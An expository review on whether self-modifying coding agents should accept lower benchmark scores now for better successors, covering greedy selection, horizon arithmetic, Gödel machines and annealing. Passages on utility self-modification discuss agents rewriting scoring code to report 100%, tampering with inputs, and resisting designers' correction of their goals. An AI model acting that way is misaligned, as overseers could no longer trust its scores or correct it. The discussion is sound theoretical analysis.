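# Whether self-modifying agents should accept a lower score now for better successors

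## Self-modifying agents, scores and local optima

A self-modifying agent is a program that changes its own code, prompts, tools or weights, and the changed version then makes the later changes. Most working examples are coding agents, in which ordinary software lets a large language model run commands and edit files. After each edit, the surrounding system tests the new version on a set of tasks, and it usually keeps the edit if the score rose and discards it if the score fell. This policy is harder to justify for a self-modifying agent than for a program that somebody else maintains, because each edit also changes the program that will write the next one, and a version that scores slightly lower now can have much better successors.

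A hypothetical coding agent can change a file only by rewriting the whole file. It solves 40 of 100 test tasks. Its failures show that it often garbles long files, so it gives itself a new tool that replaces only a chosen range of lines. The new version solves only 36 tasks, because its instructions still describe the old tool and it gets line numbers wrong on jobs it used to handle. But the agent's own source code also consists of long files, and the new tool raises the share of its self-edits that yield a working program from three in ten to five in ten. Should the system accept the four-point loss?

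*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that could at first only overwrite files, but soon wrote itself tools for editing by line range and by diff (a listing of just the lines that change). After the first edit to its own code, its score on a file-editing test rose from 82% to 87%, while its score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, fell from 17% to 14%. By the fourteenth edit, its SWE-bench score was 53%. These results don't show that the early drop was necessary, or even that the agent had got worse. Three points on 50 tasks is one or two tasks, and the system ranked versions by a mix of benchmark score, cost and running time, the last two of which had improved.

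*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reanalysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, another self-editing system from 2025. Early in one run, the model that diagnosed failures proposed the same remedy for three different failures. It was the remedy in the running example, a tool that edits only selected lines of a file. In the same logs, more attempts yielded a working agent when the agent edited itself than when the unimproved initial agent made every edit, which is the kind of effect the running example supposes. However, edits by higher-scoring parents did not gain more points than edits by lower-scoring ones.

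### Improver, clade and horizon

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model with its weights and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. It defines self-improvement as a lasting change to either part that the agent brings about through its own operation, which excludes notes that accumulate during one task and then vanish. The file-editing tool belongs to the scaffold, which is easier to change than the weights, but some models can now edit their weights too. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and blocked every form of training. The model's best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 problems it had not seen, but models from the same family with 4 and 9 billion parameters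 broke themselves with their edits.

The improver, the part of a system that proposes and makes changes, need not be the agent being improved. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) divides the loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that writes candidate updates and a gate that accepts or rejects them. The proposer stays fixed, so a better editing tool in the solver would not make the proposer more skilful. In the running example, the solver and the improver are the same program, so a change to the editing tool affects both the tasks and all later edits.

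A is the original agent, and B, the version with the new tool, is its successor, produced by one edit. B's descendants are all the versions that come from it, directly or through others. B and its descendants form a clade, the biological term for an ancestor and everything descended from it. B's improvement ability is how good its descendants tend to become, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a coding-agent system, estimates an agent's promise from results in its clade. The horizon is the number of edits, or the time, left before the run ends. If the run ends now, B has no descendants to make up for the four tasks it lost. With fifty edits left, getting five working versions in every ten edits instead of three gives about ten more versions to choose from.

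### Why the question became practical

The idea of machines that rewrite themselves is old, but for decades such machines had to search vast spaces of low-level code or raw network weights, according to Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026). A language model can instead write a plausible change to an ordinary code repository. In 2025, Robeyns and colleagues and, separately, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had agents modify their own repositories and used benchmark results to choose which versions to develop further. By 2026 companies were doing this too. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had its model M2.7 change scaffold code, test the result and keep or revert the change for more than 100 rounds, and reported a 30% gain on its internal evaluations. In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues' *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* reported that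 an agent starting at 60.0% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro reached 86.7% with the Darwin Gödel Machine's method and 88.3% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's.

Most of these systems use a benchmark to decide whether to keep each edit. Edits are expensive, with the fifteen-edit run of Robeyns and colleagues costing about $7,000, so a rule that discards the wrong versions wastes money. It is less clear how much is gained from an agent that is better at making improvements. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, and they find evidence that systems get better at producing later updates only in limited settings.

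### Score and true performance

An agent's score is its measured result on a finite set of tasks. Its true performance is its average result over all the tasks it is meant for. Gao and colleagues write true performance as an expected value, J(θ) = E[u(X, S)], where X is a task drawn at random from the whole range, S is what agent θ produces on it, and u is the mark for that output, between 0 and 1. The expected value also averages over randomness in the agent's behaviour. Nobody can compute J for a real agent, so researchers have to use the score instead.

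A measured loss (a fall in the score) is not always a real loss (a fall in true performance). Suppose that agent B solves 9 tasks that A failed and fails 13 that A solved, for a net change of minus four. Only those 22 tasks help show which version is better. If the two were equally good and each of the 22 results were a coin toss, the difference would have a standard deviation of √22, or about 4.7 tasks, so chance could easily produce a loss of four. Turnover on this scale is normal. By He's count, a typical edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine repairs about 7 tasks and breaks about 6 out of 58.

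There is another reason to doubt the four points. If A was selected through earlier comparisons on the same tasks, luck probably inflated its 40%, and a successor that scores lower may be just as good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this inflation in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. With 16 tasks for choosing between versions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 tasks not used in the choice. With 256 tasks, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

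Adding more tasks does not fix every error, because a benchmark can measure the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that when a benchmark has a time limit, a series of edits can raise the number of tasks solved within the limit from 0 to some number k, while the number the agent would solve given unlimited time falls from 2k to k. Each edit in the series raises the first number and lowers the second. A milder form of this problem occurs when the benchmark changes. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents write computer-checked proofs and face a benchmark that gets harder as they improve. The held-out results of high-scoring versions did not rise steadily over the run.

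### Local optima and score valleys

We assume for now that the scores are exact. The search is then like a walk over a landscape, where each possible version of the agent is a place, a single edit leads to a neighbouring place, and the height of the ground is the score. The picture comes from biology. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) defines a fitness landscape as the function that gives each genotype its expected fitness in a fixed environment.

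The running example has two things to change, the editing tool and the instructions that explain how to edit files. That makes four versions:

| Version | Editing tool | Instructions written for | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | whole file | whole files | 40% |
| B | line range | whole files | 36% |
| C | whole file | line ranges | 33% |
| D | line range | line ranges | 47% |

An agent at version A can become B or C in one edit, and both score lower. D scores higher than A but is two edits away. A is therefore a local optimum, a version that no single available edit improves although better versions exist. B and C form a score valley, the lower-scoring versions between a local optimum and something better. B is also a stepping stone, a version valuable for what can be built from it, whatever its own score.

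Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two changes does harm alone but helps once the other is present. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, give as their smallest example a square of four genotypes with fitnesses 1, −1, −1 and 1. They prove that the number of such squares in a landscape is at least the number of peaks minus one (for genotypes written as strings of zeros and ones, with no ties between neighbours), so a landscape with more than one peak must contain at least one. Local optima therefore come from parts that depend on each other. If each change helps or hurts regardless of the other parts, there is only one peak, and small steps reach it. The simulations in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) use a simple landscape of this sort, in which an agent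 is a string of zeros and ones and each corrected digit brings it closer to an ideal program. The landscape for real agents is probably rougher, since a tool, its instructions and the code that reads its output have to fit together.

Whether A is a local optimum depends on which edits are available. An improver that can change the tool and the instructions together can go straight from A to D, with no valley to cross. Similarly, Saona and colleagues note that two genotype peaks that look separate in a small sample may turn out to lie on one ridge when researchers map more of the landscape. A language model may well update the instructions along with the tool. Valleys matter only where the model doesn't identify the need for the second change, or where the combined edit is too large to get right in one attempt.

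### The greedy rule

The greedy rule accepts an edit only if it raises the score, and always builds on the best version so far. Gao and colleagues call it a common approach. Hu and Tang study a form that scores several candidates per round on the same tasks as the current version and commits the best one only if it beats the current version.

Under this rule, the system in the table starts with A, which scores 40%. The improver proposes the new tool, which lowers the score to 36%, so the system discards B. It then proposes the new instructions, which lower the score to 33%, so the system discards C. The next proposal starts from A again. As long as each edit contains one change, the system stays at 40% however long the horizon and however many candidates it tries per round, because it can reach D only through versions it has discarded. The rule can also fail where there is no local optimum,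 because the score leaves out B's better record at editing itself. A greedy system would discard B for a one-point loss even if B were a much better improver.

Still, most edits that lower the score are just bad edits. In the runs where Hu and Tang checked every candidate on held-out tasks, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first improved on the version they were meant to replace. Greedy search also does well when the proposals are good. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), a language model made the proposals, and greedy search matched or beat simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts worse versions, across the four tasks while using two to three times fewer evaluations. Most of the gain came in the first round. But those were standard machine-learning optimisation problems in which the model adjusted something other than itself, so a lower-scoring version had no chance to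 become a better improver.

The greedy rule also accepts updates that make the agent worse. In experiments by Gao and colleagues on three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.59% of the updates that a greedy gate accepted were inferior and had passed because of noise or overfitting to the validation tasks.

### Three decisions behind the word "accept"

To say that a system "accepts" a loss can mean quite different things, at different prices.

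Accepting B's lower score can mean that B replaces A as the working agent. B then does the users' tasks and writes the next edit. If the drop is real, B completes four fewer of every hundred tasks until a better agent replaces it. If the system kept no copy of A, it can't restore A.

Accepting a lower score can mean that the system keeps B as a possible parent while A stays in service. This requires an archive, a store of earlier versions from which new ones can start. Zhang and colleagues use one for this purpose. Users lose nothing, but some edits and test runs go to B's descendants instead of A's. Storing old versions is not enough if they cannot become parents. In the system of Robeyns and colleagues, the agent consults an archive for ideas, but only the best version so far writes the next one. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) uses one rule to pick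 the version to build on and another to pick the single agent that the search returns at the end, so a version like B could be the parent of everything useful without ever reaching a user. The returned agent is the one that solved the most tasks in a set reserved for steering the search.

Accepting a lower score can also mean refusing an edit that would raise it. Suppose that A, which scores 40%, could also become E, which keeps the whole-file tool and adds checks and retries around it. E scores 43%, but its retry code spreads through the whole program and makes the tool very hard to replace. If the system refuses E, its score stays at 40%, so the record of the run shows no loss even though the agent scores three points lower than it could have. Refusing E also requires the system to predict that E's descendants will do worse than A's before either agent has any. An archive makes the choice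 easier because it can keep both agents, so the system can decide later which to build on.

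## Weighing a loss against the edits that remain

The usual rule in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is and "expected" means averaged over everything that might happen. For a self-modifying agent, this means judging an edit by all the results that follow from it until the run ends. The system should accept B if the extra progress expected from its descendants outweighs B's four lost points. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose scores are exact and the system must commit to one agent, with no way back to the other.

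### Immediate reward and long-run value

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has separate names for the next result of an action and for its total consequences. The immediate reward is what the action brings at the next step. The Q-value is the expected total of that reward and all later ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define it in essentially this form:

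Q(h, a) = E[u + γV(h′)]

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, u is the immediate reward and h′ is the history one step later. V(h′) is the expected value of everything after that, if the agent keeps following its policy (its rule for choosing actions). The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps later counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now.

If γ is 0, the Q-value is just the immediate reward. The greedy rule amounts to this case, so it discards B. As γ rises, V gets more weight, and B can have the higher Q-value despite its lower immediate reward.

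In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to coding agents. The situation is the current archive of agents, the action is the choice of which agent to modify next, and the Q-value is the expected performance of the agent that the search returns at the end. They point out that a search with this aim might first improve the agents' ability to improve themselves, neglecting the benchmark until later.

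### How many edits repay four points

Suppose that A's line gains an average of 1 point per later edit. Five in ten of B's self-edits produce a working program, compared with three in ten of A's, so B's line would gain about 1.67 points per edit if each working program added as many points as one of A's. At a more cautious 1.5 points per edit, B's line scores 36 + 1.5n after n further edits, while A's line scores 40 + n.

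If only the final agent counts, as in a search that releases one agent when it finishes, the change is worth making when more than 8 edits remain, because B's line catches up after 8.

If the agents work for users throughout the run, every version's score counts, so B's line has to make up for all the points it lost before it drew level. Its total advantage is the sum of 0.5k − 4 for k from 0 to n, which equals (n + 1)(n/4 − 4). This is positive only if n is more than 16, because the line takes eight edits to draw level and another eight to make up the lost points.

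| Further edits | Final score, A's line | Final score, B's line | Sum of scores, A's line | Sum of scores, B's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 42 | 210 | 195 |
| 8 | 48 | 48 | 396 | 378 |
| 16 | 56 | 60 | 816 | 816 |
| 20 | 60 | 66 | 1,050 | 1,071 |

More generally, an edit that lowers the score by L points but adds g points to the gain from each later edit breaks even after L/g edits if only the final agent counts, and after 2L/g if every version does. The acceptable loss therefore shrinks as fewer edits remain. If only the final agent counts and an edit adds half a point to each later gain, a loss of almost 10 points is acceptable with 20 edits left, but only a loss of less than 2 points with 4 left. A fixed tolerance, such as accepting any drop of up to three points, would be too strict early in the run and too loose near the end.

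An endless run has no final agent, and the plain sum of its scores is infinite, so it needs discounting. The discounted advantage of B's line is 0.5γ/(1 − γ)² − 4/(1 − γ). This is positive when γ/(1 − γ) is more than 8, which means that γ must exceed 8/9. With γ at 0.95, B's line is worth 1,290 and A's 1,180. With γ at 0.8, B's line is worth 210 and A's 220. (A score can't really grow forever, but a ceiling of 100 hardly moves the threshold, because at γ = 8/9 the fortieth edit already has less than 1% of the weight of the present.)

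The number 8 appears again because discounting also describes a run that might stop at any time, with γ as the chance that it continues after each version. The expected number of further edits is then γ/(1 − γ), which is 8 when γ is 8/9. In such a run, counting only the final agent leads to the same choice as counting every version, since the expected final score is the discounted sum multiplied by 1 − γ. An average of 8 further edits is enough even when every version counts, because a few runs last much longer and B's line gains a lot in those.

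The same method applies to a score valley, where B is valuable because it can lead to one particular successor, D. D has both the new tool and matching instructions, scores 47, and is one edit away from B. Suppose one edit remains, A can't improve in a single edit, and B either becomes D or stays at 36. If only the final agent counts, accepting B gives a higher expected score than keeping A, which scores 40, when the chance of reaching D is above 4/11, or about 36%.

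### When the faster growth is uncertain

Now suppose that B's faster growth is no longer certain but has probability p, and that otherwise B's line gains 1 point per edit, like A's, and stays four points behind. With 20 edits left and only the final agent counting, staying with A gives 60. Accepting B gives 66 with probability p and 56 otherwise, or 56 + 10p on average, so p must exceed 0.4 for B to be the better choice. If every version counts, p must exceed 0.8. With n edits left, these thresholds become 8/n and 16/n, so even certain growth doesn't justify accepting B when 8 or fewer edits remain in the first case, or 16 or fewer in the second.

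The estimate of p therefore matters as much as the size of the loss. The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs contain mixed evidence on whether better agents make better edits, so an estimate of p based on them could reasonably fall on either side of 0.4.

The option to return to A makes B worth choosing at a lower p. If two edits were enough to reveal whether B's growth was real, and the system could then switch back, a wrong guess would lose 2 points instead of 4, and p would need to exceed only 0.25.

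### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that applies the whole-horizon rule to every change in its own code. The program runs on a computer with a lifetime of T steps and receives rewards from its environment. In the standard version, its utility at any moment is the expected, undiscounted sum of all rewards from then until T. Rewards count throughout the machine's life, so this utility corresponds to the stricter threshold of 16 edits in the running example.

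The initial software has two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver that interacts with the environment and need not be any good. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs that a particular rewrite of the software would be useful. These proofs rely on axioms in the software that describe the hardware, the resources each instruction uses, what is known about the environment, the utility function and the initial software itself. Schmidhuber notes that the software can describe itself without circularity, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

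The machine then works as follows:

1. The proof searcher runs many short programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time in proportion to a probability fixed in advance. These programs can also write a candidate replacement for the machine's current code.
2. After each new line of proof, the searcher can check whether it has reached a target theorem. A target theorem states that switching to the candidate at a given time t₁ has higher utility than not switching at t₁.
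3. If it has, and t₁ has not passed, the machine waits until t₁ and hands control to the candidate.
4. The candidate may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that does not switch keeps its current code, which goes on searching for other rewrites. The utility of not switching therefore already includes the value of every better rewrite that the proof searcher might find later, as well as the utility lost by waiting for it. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost immediately. It states that, if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative.

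This test is harder than asking whether B's line will beat A's line as it stands. With 20 edits left, B's scores total 1,071 and A's total 1,050. But if A's searcher is likely to find the combined edit that leads straight to D soon, waiting is worth more than 1,050, and the machine may be right to refuse B.

Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck in a local optimum the way a greedy search can. It can accept a rewrite that lowers reward at the next step if later gains outweigh the loss. In one example, a machine with a 100-year lifetime spends 10 years building faster hardware because it has proved that this will raise its total reward. If it earned nothing during those 10 years and reward were proportional to speed, the new hardware would have to be only about 11% faster to make up for the lost reward.

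The guarantee of global optimality holds only relative to the axioms, utility function and proof searcher that the machine started with, and only for switches that take place. If the searcher never finds a target theorem, the machine keeps running its original code, however poor that code is. From the outside, it looks just like a machine stuck in a local optimum. The guarantee also concerns expected utility, so a switch can be the right decision and still turn out badly.

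The theorem does address the worry that a good first change might open the way to a harmful second one. A proof that a change is useful already accounts for every later rewrite, because the rewards it compares include the effects of those rewrites. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm instead tested changes in hindsight, by the rewards that followed them.

Some target theorems should be easy to prove, because the machine only has to show which utility is higher, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, where the benefit over a long life obviously exceeds the few steps that the change takes. The machine won't be able to prove many others. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine has to pass over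 some useful changes, along with those whose proofs it can't find in time. Schmidhuber shows that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-writing program would need alone, but that factor is about 10³⁰ for a program of 30 instructions, each chosen from ten equally likely possibilities.

For a coding agent, the axioms are probably a bigger obstacle than the search for a proof. To prove that B's line will do better than A's, the agent would need a formal description of how its language model responds to prompts, which edits the model will propose and which tasks users will bring. Better theorem provers shorten the search, but they can't supply that description. The axioms can contain probabilities, so uncertainty alone doesn't rule out a proof. Given an axiom that p is 0.9, proving that B is the better choice over 20 edits takes a few lines of arithmetic, but nobody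 knows p.

Schmidhuber answers the complaint that a Gödel machine must pass up improvements it can't prove by saying that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers regularly adopt changes that they can't prove useful, because tests make an improvement likely, and the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 do the same. Wang and colleagues keep the Gödel machine as the ideal but give up the proofs. They simplify the setting by assuming that only the final agent counts, tests are repeatable, every edit uses one unit of the budget and proofs use none. They show that, under those assumptions, a system that knew each agent's clade-metaproductivity (the expected performance of the version finally selected from its clade) could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

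### One-time costs and lasting gains

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) uses economics to reach a similar view of self-improvement, arguing that sufficiently advanced systems with almost any goal will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the reason most simply. A system spends resources once to discover and install a more efficient method, then benefits for the rest of its life. It should therefore make such improvements early, when it has the most time left to use them.

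B fits this argument only in part. The work of writing and testing the new tool happens once, but the four-point drop lasts until somebody repairs it. Suppose the next edit only updates the instructions, which brings B's line back to 40, and the line then gains 1.5 points per edit as before. If only the final agent counts, the change is now worthwhile if more than 3 further edits remain, instead of more than 8. If every version counts, it is worthwhile if more than 7 remain, instead of more than 16. A loss with a known, simple repair is therefore much easier to justify than an unexplained loss of the same size.

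Omohundro's conclusion is also much broader than the arithmetic behind it. In *AI prediction case study 5*, drawn from a longer paper on AI predictions, Kaj Sotala, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and a co-author separate a weak claim, that advanced AI systems could develop such tendencies, from a strong claim, that they very likely would. They accept the weak claim but find that the strong one needs further assumptions. Their main counterexample is people, many of whom make little effort to become more rational or more capable. One commenter replied that people have short productive lives and high discount rates, so many efforts to improve themselves would not be worthwhile. If so, people are a poor counterexample, but the tendency then depends on the agent's horizon. An agent with a short horizon or a low γ can be right, by its own standards, to refuse B.

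Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, observed that a better algorithm improves a system's performance forever, but an edit that subtly alters its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, throughout its future. He therefore expected self-modifying systems to study themselves closely before changing anything and to protect their utility functions.

### Whose utility judges the successor

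The comparison used the same test for A and B. A self-modifying agent may also be able to change the test, or whatever part of its code represents its goal. The value of an edit then depends on whether it is judged by the old goal or the new one.

Everitt and colleagues use a chess-playing agent to illustrate the problem. The agent earns rewards for legal moves and for wins, but a bug in its text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether it should do so depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing it, and in each case measure the agent's actual performance by the utility function it started with.

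A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have by then. Switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is provably optimal for such an agent, because it then gets the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). A chess-playing agent that does this can become arbitrarily bad at chess. In the running example, the equivalent is an edit that makes the scoring code report 100% for every version. Judged by the new code, this is a gain of 60 points.

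An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts that its current policy will choose all its later actions, even if it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent assigns the same value to modifying itself and to leaving itself alone. It would expect 40 + n from both A and B, because the four-point loss and the faster growth both come from the changed program, which it leaves out of its predictions. It would be just as indifferent to an edit that broke it completely.

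A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts that the changed program will choose its later actions. This agent refuses the constant function, because a successor that gets the maximum score for any move would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal by this standard, every policy the agent later switches to also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise.

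The theorem is about agents that already act optimally, so it doesn't show that a limited agent will choose well between A and B. But a limited agent can still value an edit the same way, by predicting what the changed program will do and judging the result by the goal held before the change. For a coding agent, that means scoring B's descendants with the same code that scored A, and giving an edit to the scoring code no credit for the scores that the edited code produces.

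The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but B's effects are in doubt. It covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to make a loss look like a win.

Realistic agents also have drawbacks, which Everitt and colleagues list. If the designers got the utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also remove its own exploration, the actions it takes to learn, because exploring typically lowers expected utility by its current estimate. A self-improving system tries low-scoring versions partly to learn how their descendants turn out. If it can also edit its search rule, an overconfident early estimate could lead it to abolish the trials that would have corrected that estimate.

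Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the same concern about goals but reaches the opposite conclusion to Omohundro's. An improved successor with different goals threatens the agent that made it, for the same reasons that a powerful AI with the wrong goals threatens people. Copying the goal may not be enough. If an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, and it builds a better AI that gets credit only for its own, it has created a competitor. Salib therefore expects most AIs that can improve themselves to have good reasons not to, unless they can also ensure the successor shares their goals.

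In the running example, let q be the probability that B's line ends up pursuing a different goal, which is worth nothing by A's standards. With 20 edits left and only the final agent counting, B is worth 66(1 − q) and A is worth 60, so B is the better choice only if q is below 1/11, or about 9%. More edits can make up for B's lower starting score, but not for a changed goal. Even if scores could grow without limit, no number of edits would justify the change once q reached one third, because B's expected gain per edit, 1.5(1 − q), would then be no higher than A's.

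### Why an agent without limits would not modify itself

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proves that one kind of agent never has a reason to accept B or any other edit. At each step, this agent chooses both an action and the program that will choose the next action, picking the pair with the highest expected value. It keeps its program forever, assuming that the environment can affect it only through what it observes, that it has enough computing power to evaluate every option exactly, and that it changes its program only for a strict improvement.

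The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history a different program would do strictly better. Then after some next observation, that program's choice must be worth more than the agent's. But by definition the agent makes the best available choice after every history, so no such program exists.

Hibbard's agent keeps its program partly because the third assumption settles ties in favour of no change. Everitt and colleagues strengthen this result by showing that a realistic agent's changes are essentially harmless however it settles ties. They also note that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents too, so on its own it offers little protection against accidental damage.

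All the value of B in the running example therefore comes from A's limits. An agent with unlimited computing power would not garble long files or miss the combined edit, so it would not need to accept a lower score first to reach a better successor. Hibbard argues that real agents have limited resources, and that an agent which takes those limits into account will act to increase its resources. By this reasoning, accepting a lower score can be worthwhile only if it relieves some limit on what the agent can do or find.

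Hibbard also concludes that his agent will not change its utility function or its discount factor. The discount factor determines whether B is worth accepting. An agent with γ at 0.8 refuses B, and it has no reason to raise its γ to 0.95, since by its present standards the more patient agent would make worse choices. A system's designers therefore have to set the right horizon at the start, because they can't count on the agent to lengthen it.

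In all these theories, an agent may accept a lower score now if the resulting future is better by its present goal. The same standard rules out nearly every change to the goal itself. Schmidhuber's machine may replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. Omohundro allows three unusual exceptions, in which the utility function refers to its own stored value, the function takes up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile, or the agent deters attackers by visibly giving itself a desire for revenge.

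## Search rules that accept a lower score

Comparing B's line with A's over the whole horizon requires an estimate of how fast each will grow, which a search usually lacks at the start. Many search algorithms therefore accept some lower scores without a forecast. Most of them keep a single current version and build every edit on it, so if they accept B, the next edit starts from B. The system can still save the best version so far and return it at the end.

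### The Metropolis rule

The best-known rule of this kind is the Metropolis rule, which comes from statistical physics. It accepts every edit that raises the score or leaves it unchanged, and it accepts a drop of Δ points with probability exp(−Δ/T). Raising T, called the temperature, makes the search more likely to accept a given drop. At T = 2, it accepts a 3-point drop about 22% of the time (exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22) and a 10-point drop about 0.7% of the time.

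In the running example, the rule accepts B's four-point drop 13.5% of the time and C's seven-point drop 3% of the time. If each proposal is equally likely to change the tool or the instructions, the search leaves A after about 12 proposals on average. From B or C, the next proposal leads either back to A or on to D, and the rule accepts both because both raise the score. Half of the departures from A therefore lead to D, and the search reaches it after 26 proposals on average. The greedy rule never reaches D. The average is 210 proposals at T = 1 and 9 at T = 4.

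A high temperature looks good here because there are only four versions. In a larger search, it also means repeatedly accepting small losses. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues, 2023) studies strings of n zeros and ones, where the score is the number of ones and each proposal flips one random digit. Easy progress ends when gains and accepted losses balance, at about n/(1 + e^(1/T)) zeros. With 100 digits and T = 2, that is 38 zeros. Getting down to one zero requires a T of about 0.22, and at that temperature the search accepts a four-point drop about once in 96 million tries.

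The rule also treats all four-point drops alike. B passes exactly as often as a version that lost four points to an ordinary bug.

### Cooling schedules

Simulated annealing uses the Metropolis rule but lowers the temperature during the run, so the search can pass through low-scoring candidates early and mostly accepts improvements late. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a typical version for searching over programs. The algorithm lowers the temperature by a constant factor, can occasionally raise it again, and keeps the best program found. The acceptable loss shrinks during the run, as in the horizon arithmetic, but the schedule includes no estimate of what a loss might lead to.

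Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, proved how slow the cooling has to be. The depth of a local optimum is, roughly, the smallest drop below it that a search must accept to reach something better. A's depth is 4, the drop on the route through B. If the temperature at step t is c/log(1 + t), the probability that the search is at a best version approaches 1 if and only if c is at least the depth of the deepest local optimum that is not a best version.

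Under this schedule, the search accepts a drop of d points at step t with probability (1 + t)^(−d/c). If c is at least d, these probabilities add up to infinity over an endless run, so the search always gets another chance to leave. If c is smaller, the sum is finite and the search can stay trapped forever.

The guarantee is expensive because the temperature falls slowly. For a depth of 10, it reaches 1 only after about 22,000 proposals and 0.5 after about 485 million. At the roughly $470 per edit that Robeyns and colleagues paid, 22,000 proposals would cost about $10 million. The schedule also depends on the depth, which nobody knows in advance.

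For shorter runs, *Escaping Local Minima* (Ramachandran and Krishnamachari, 2026) calculates exact average escape times for a simple landscape with one poor basin and one good one. Lower values are better in this landscape, so a basin corresponds to a peak. The search then ran at a temperature of 10 before switching abruptly to 3. Switching too early leaves the search in the poor basin, and switching too late wastes steps on backtracking. The best moment to switch generally came later when the predicted escape time was longer. But Ramachandran and Krishnamachari could predict that time only because they had designed the landscape themselves.

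### Valley length and valley depth

At T = 2, a single 10-point drop is accepted 0.7% of the time. Ten successive 1-point drops are each accepted 61% of the time, so the chance that all ten are accepted is also 0.7%. Dividing a descent into more steps therefore doesn't change these odds. A rule that never accepts a loss is limited instead by the number of changes needed to cross the low-scoring region, because one proposal has to contain all of them.

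Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation*, turned this contrast into theorems. Their valley is a path of n-digit strings, each one digit different from the next. The score falls by d₁ points over ℓ₁ steps, then rises by d₂ points over ℓ₂ steps, with d₂ larger than d₁. They compare two searches:

- An elitist search, meaning one that never gives up its best version, flips each digit with probability 1/n and accepts the result only if the score is at least as high. Its average crossing time grows as n^ℓ\*, where ℓ\* = ℓ₁ + ⌈d₁ℓ₂/d₂⌉ is the number of steps to the first point at least as high as the start.
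- A Metropolis search flips one digit at a time. Apart from constant factors, its average time lies between n·exp((d₁/T)(1 − 1/ℓ₁)) and n·exp((d₁/T)(1 + 1/ℓ₁)), plus n·ℓ₂ for the final climb. This holds if both slopes are steep enough, relative to T, for the search to climb reliably.

With 10,000 digits and T = 1, and leaving out constant factors and the final climb, the formulas give these numbers of proposals:

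| Valley | Elitist search | Metropolis search |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps down by 4 points, 4 steps up by 8 | 10²⁴ | 0.2 to 1.5 million |
| Twice as long | 10⁴⁸ | 0.3 to 0.9 million |
| Twice as deep and twice as high | 10²⁴ | 4 to 220 million |

Depth matters only relative to the temperature T, so someone who knew the valley in advance could raise T to suit it. The search time would then depend on length again, growing as n·c^ℓ₁ for a constant c, which is still far below n^ℓ₁. Oliveto and colleagues found the same pattern for a rule from population genetics that can also reject improvements.

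They also joined many valleys into a chain in which each peak is higher than the last. When a Metropolis search moves from one peak to a neighbouring one, the odds that it goes to the lower neighbour rather than the higher one are exp(−(d₂ − d₁)/T) to 1. At T = 2, 97% of these moves go up if each peak is seven points higher than the last, as with A and D, but only 62% do if each is one point higher. The search therefore advances along the chain, and its total time is roughly the time for one valley multiplied by the number of valleys.

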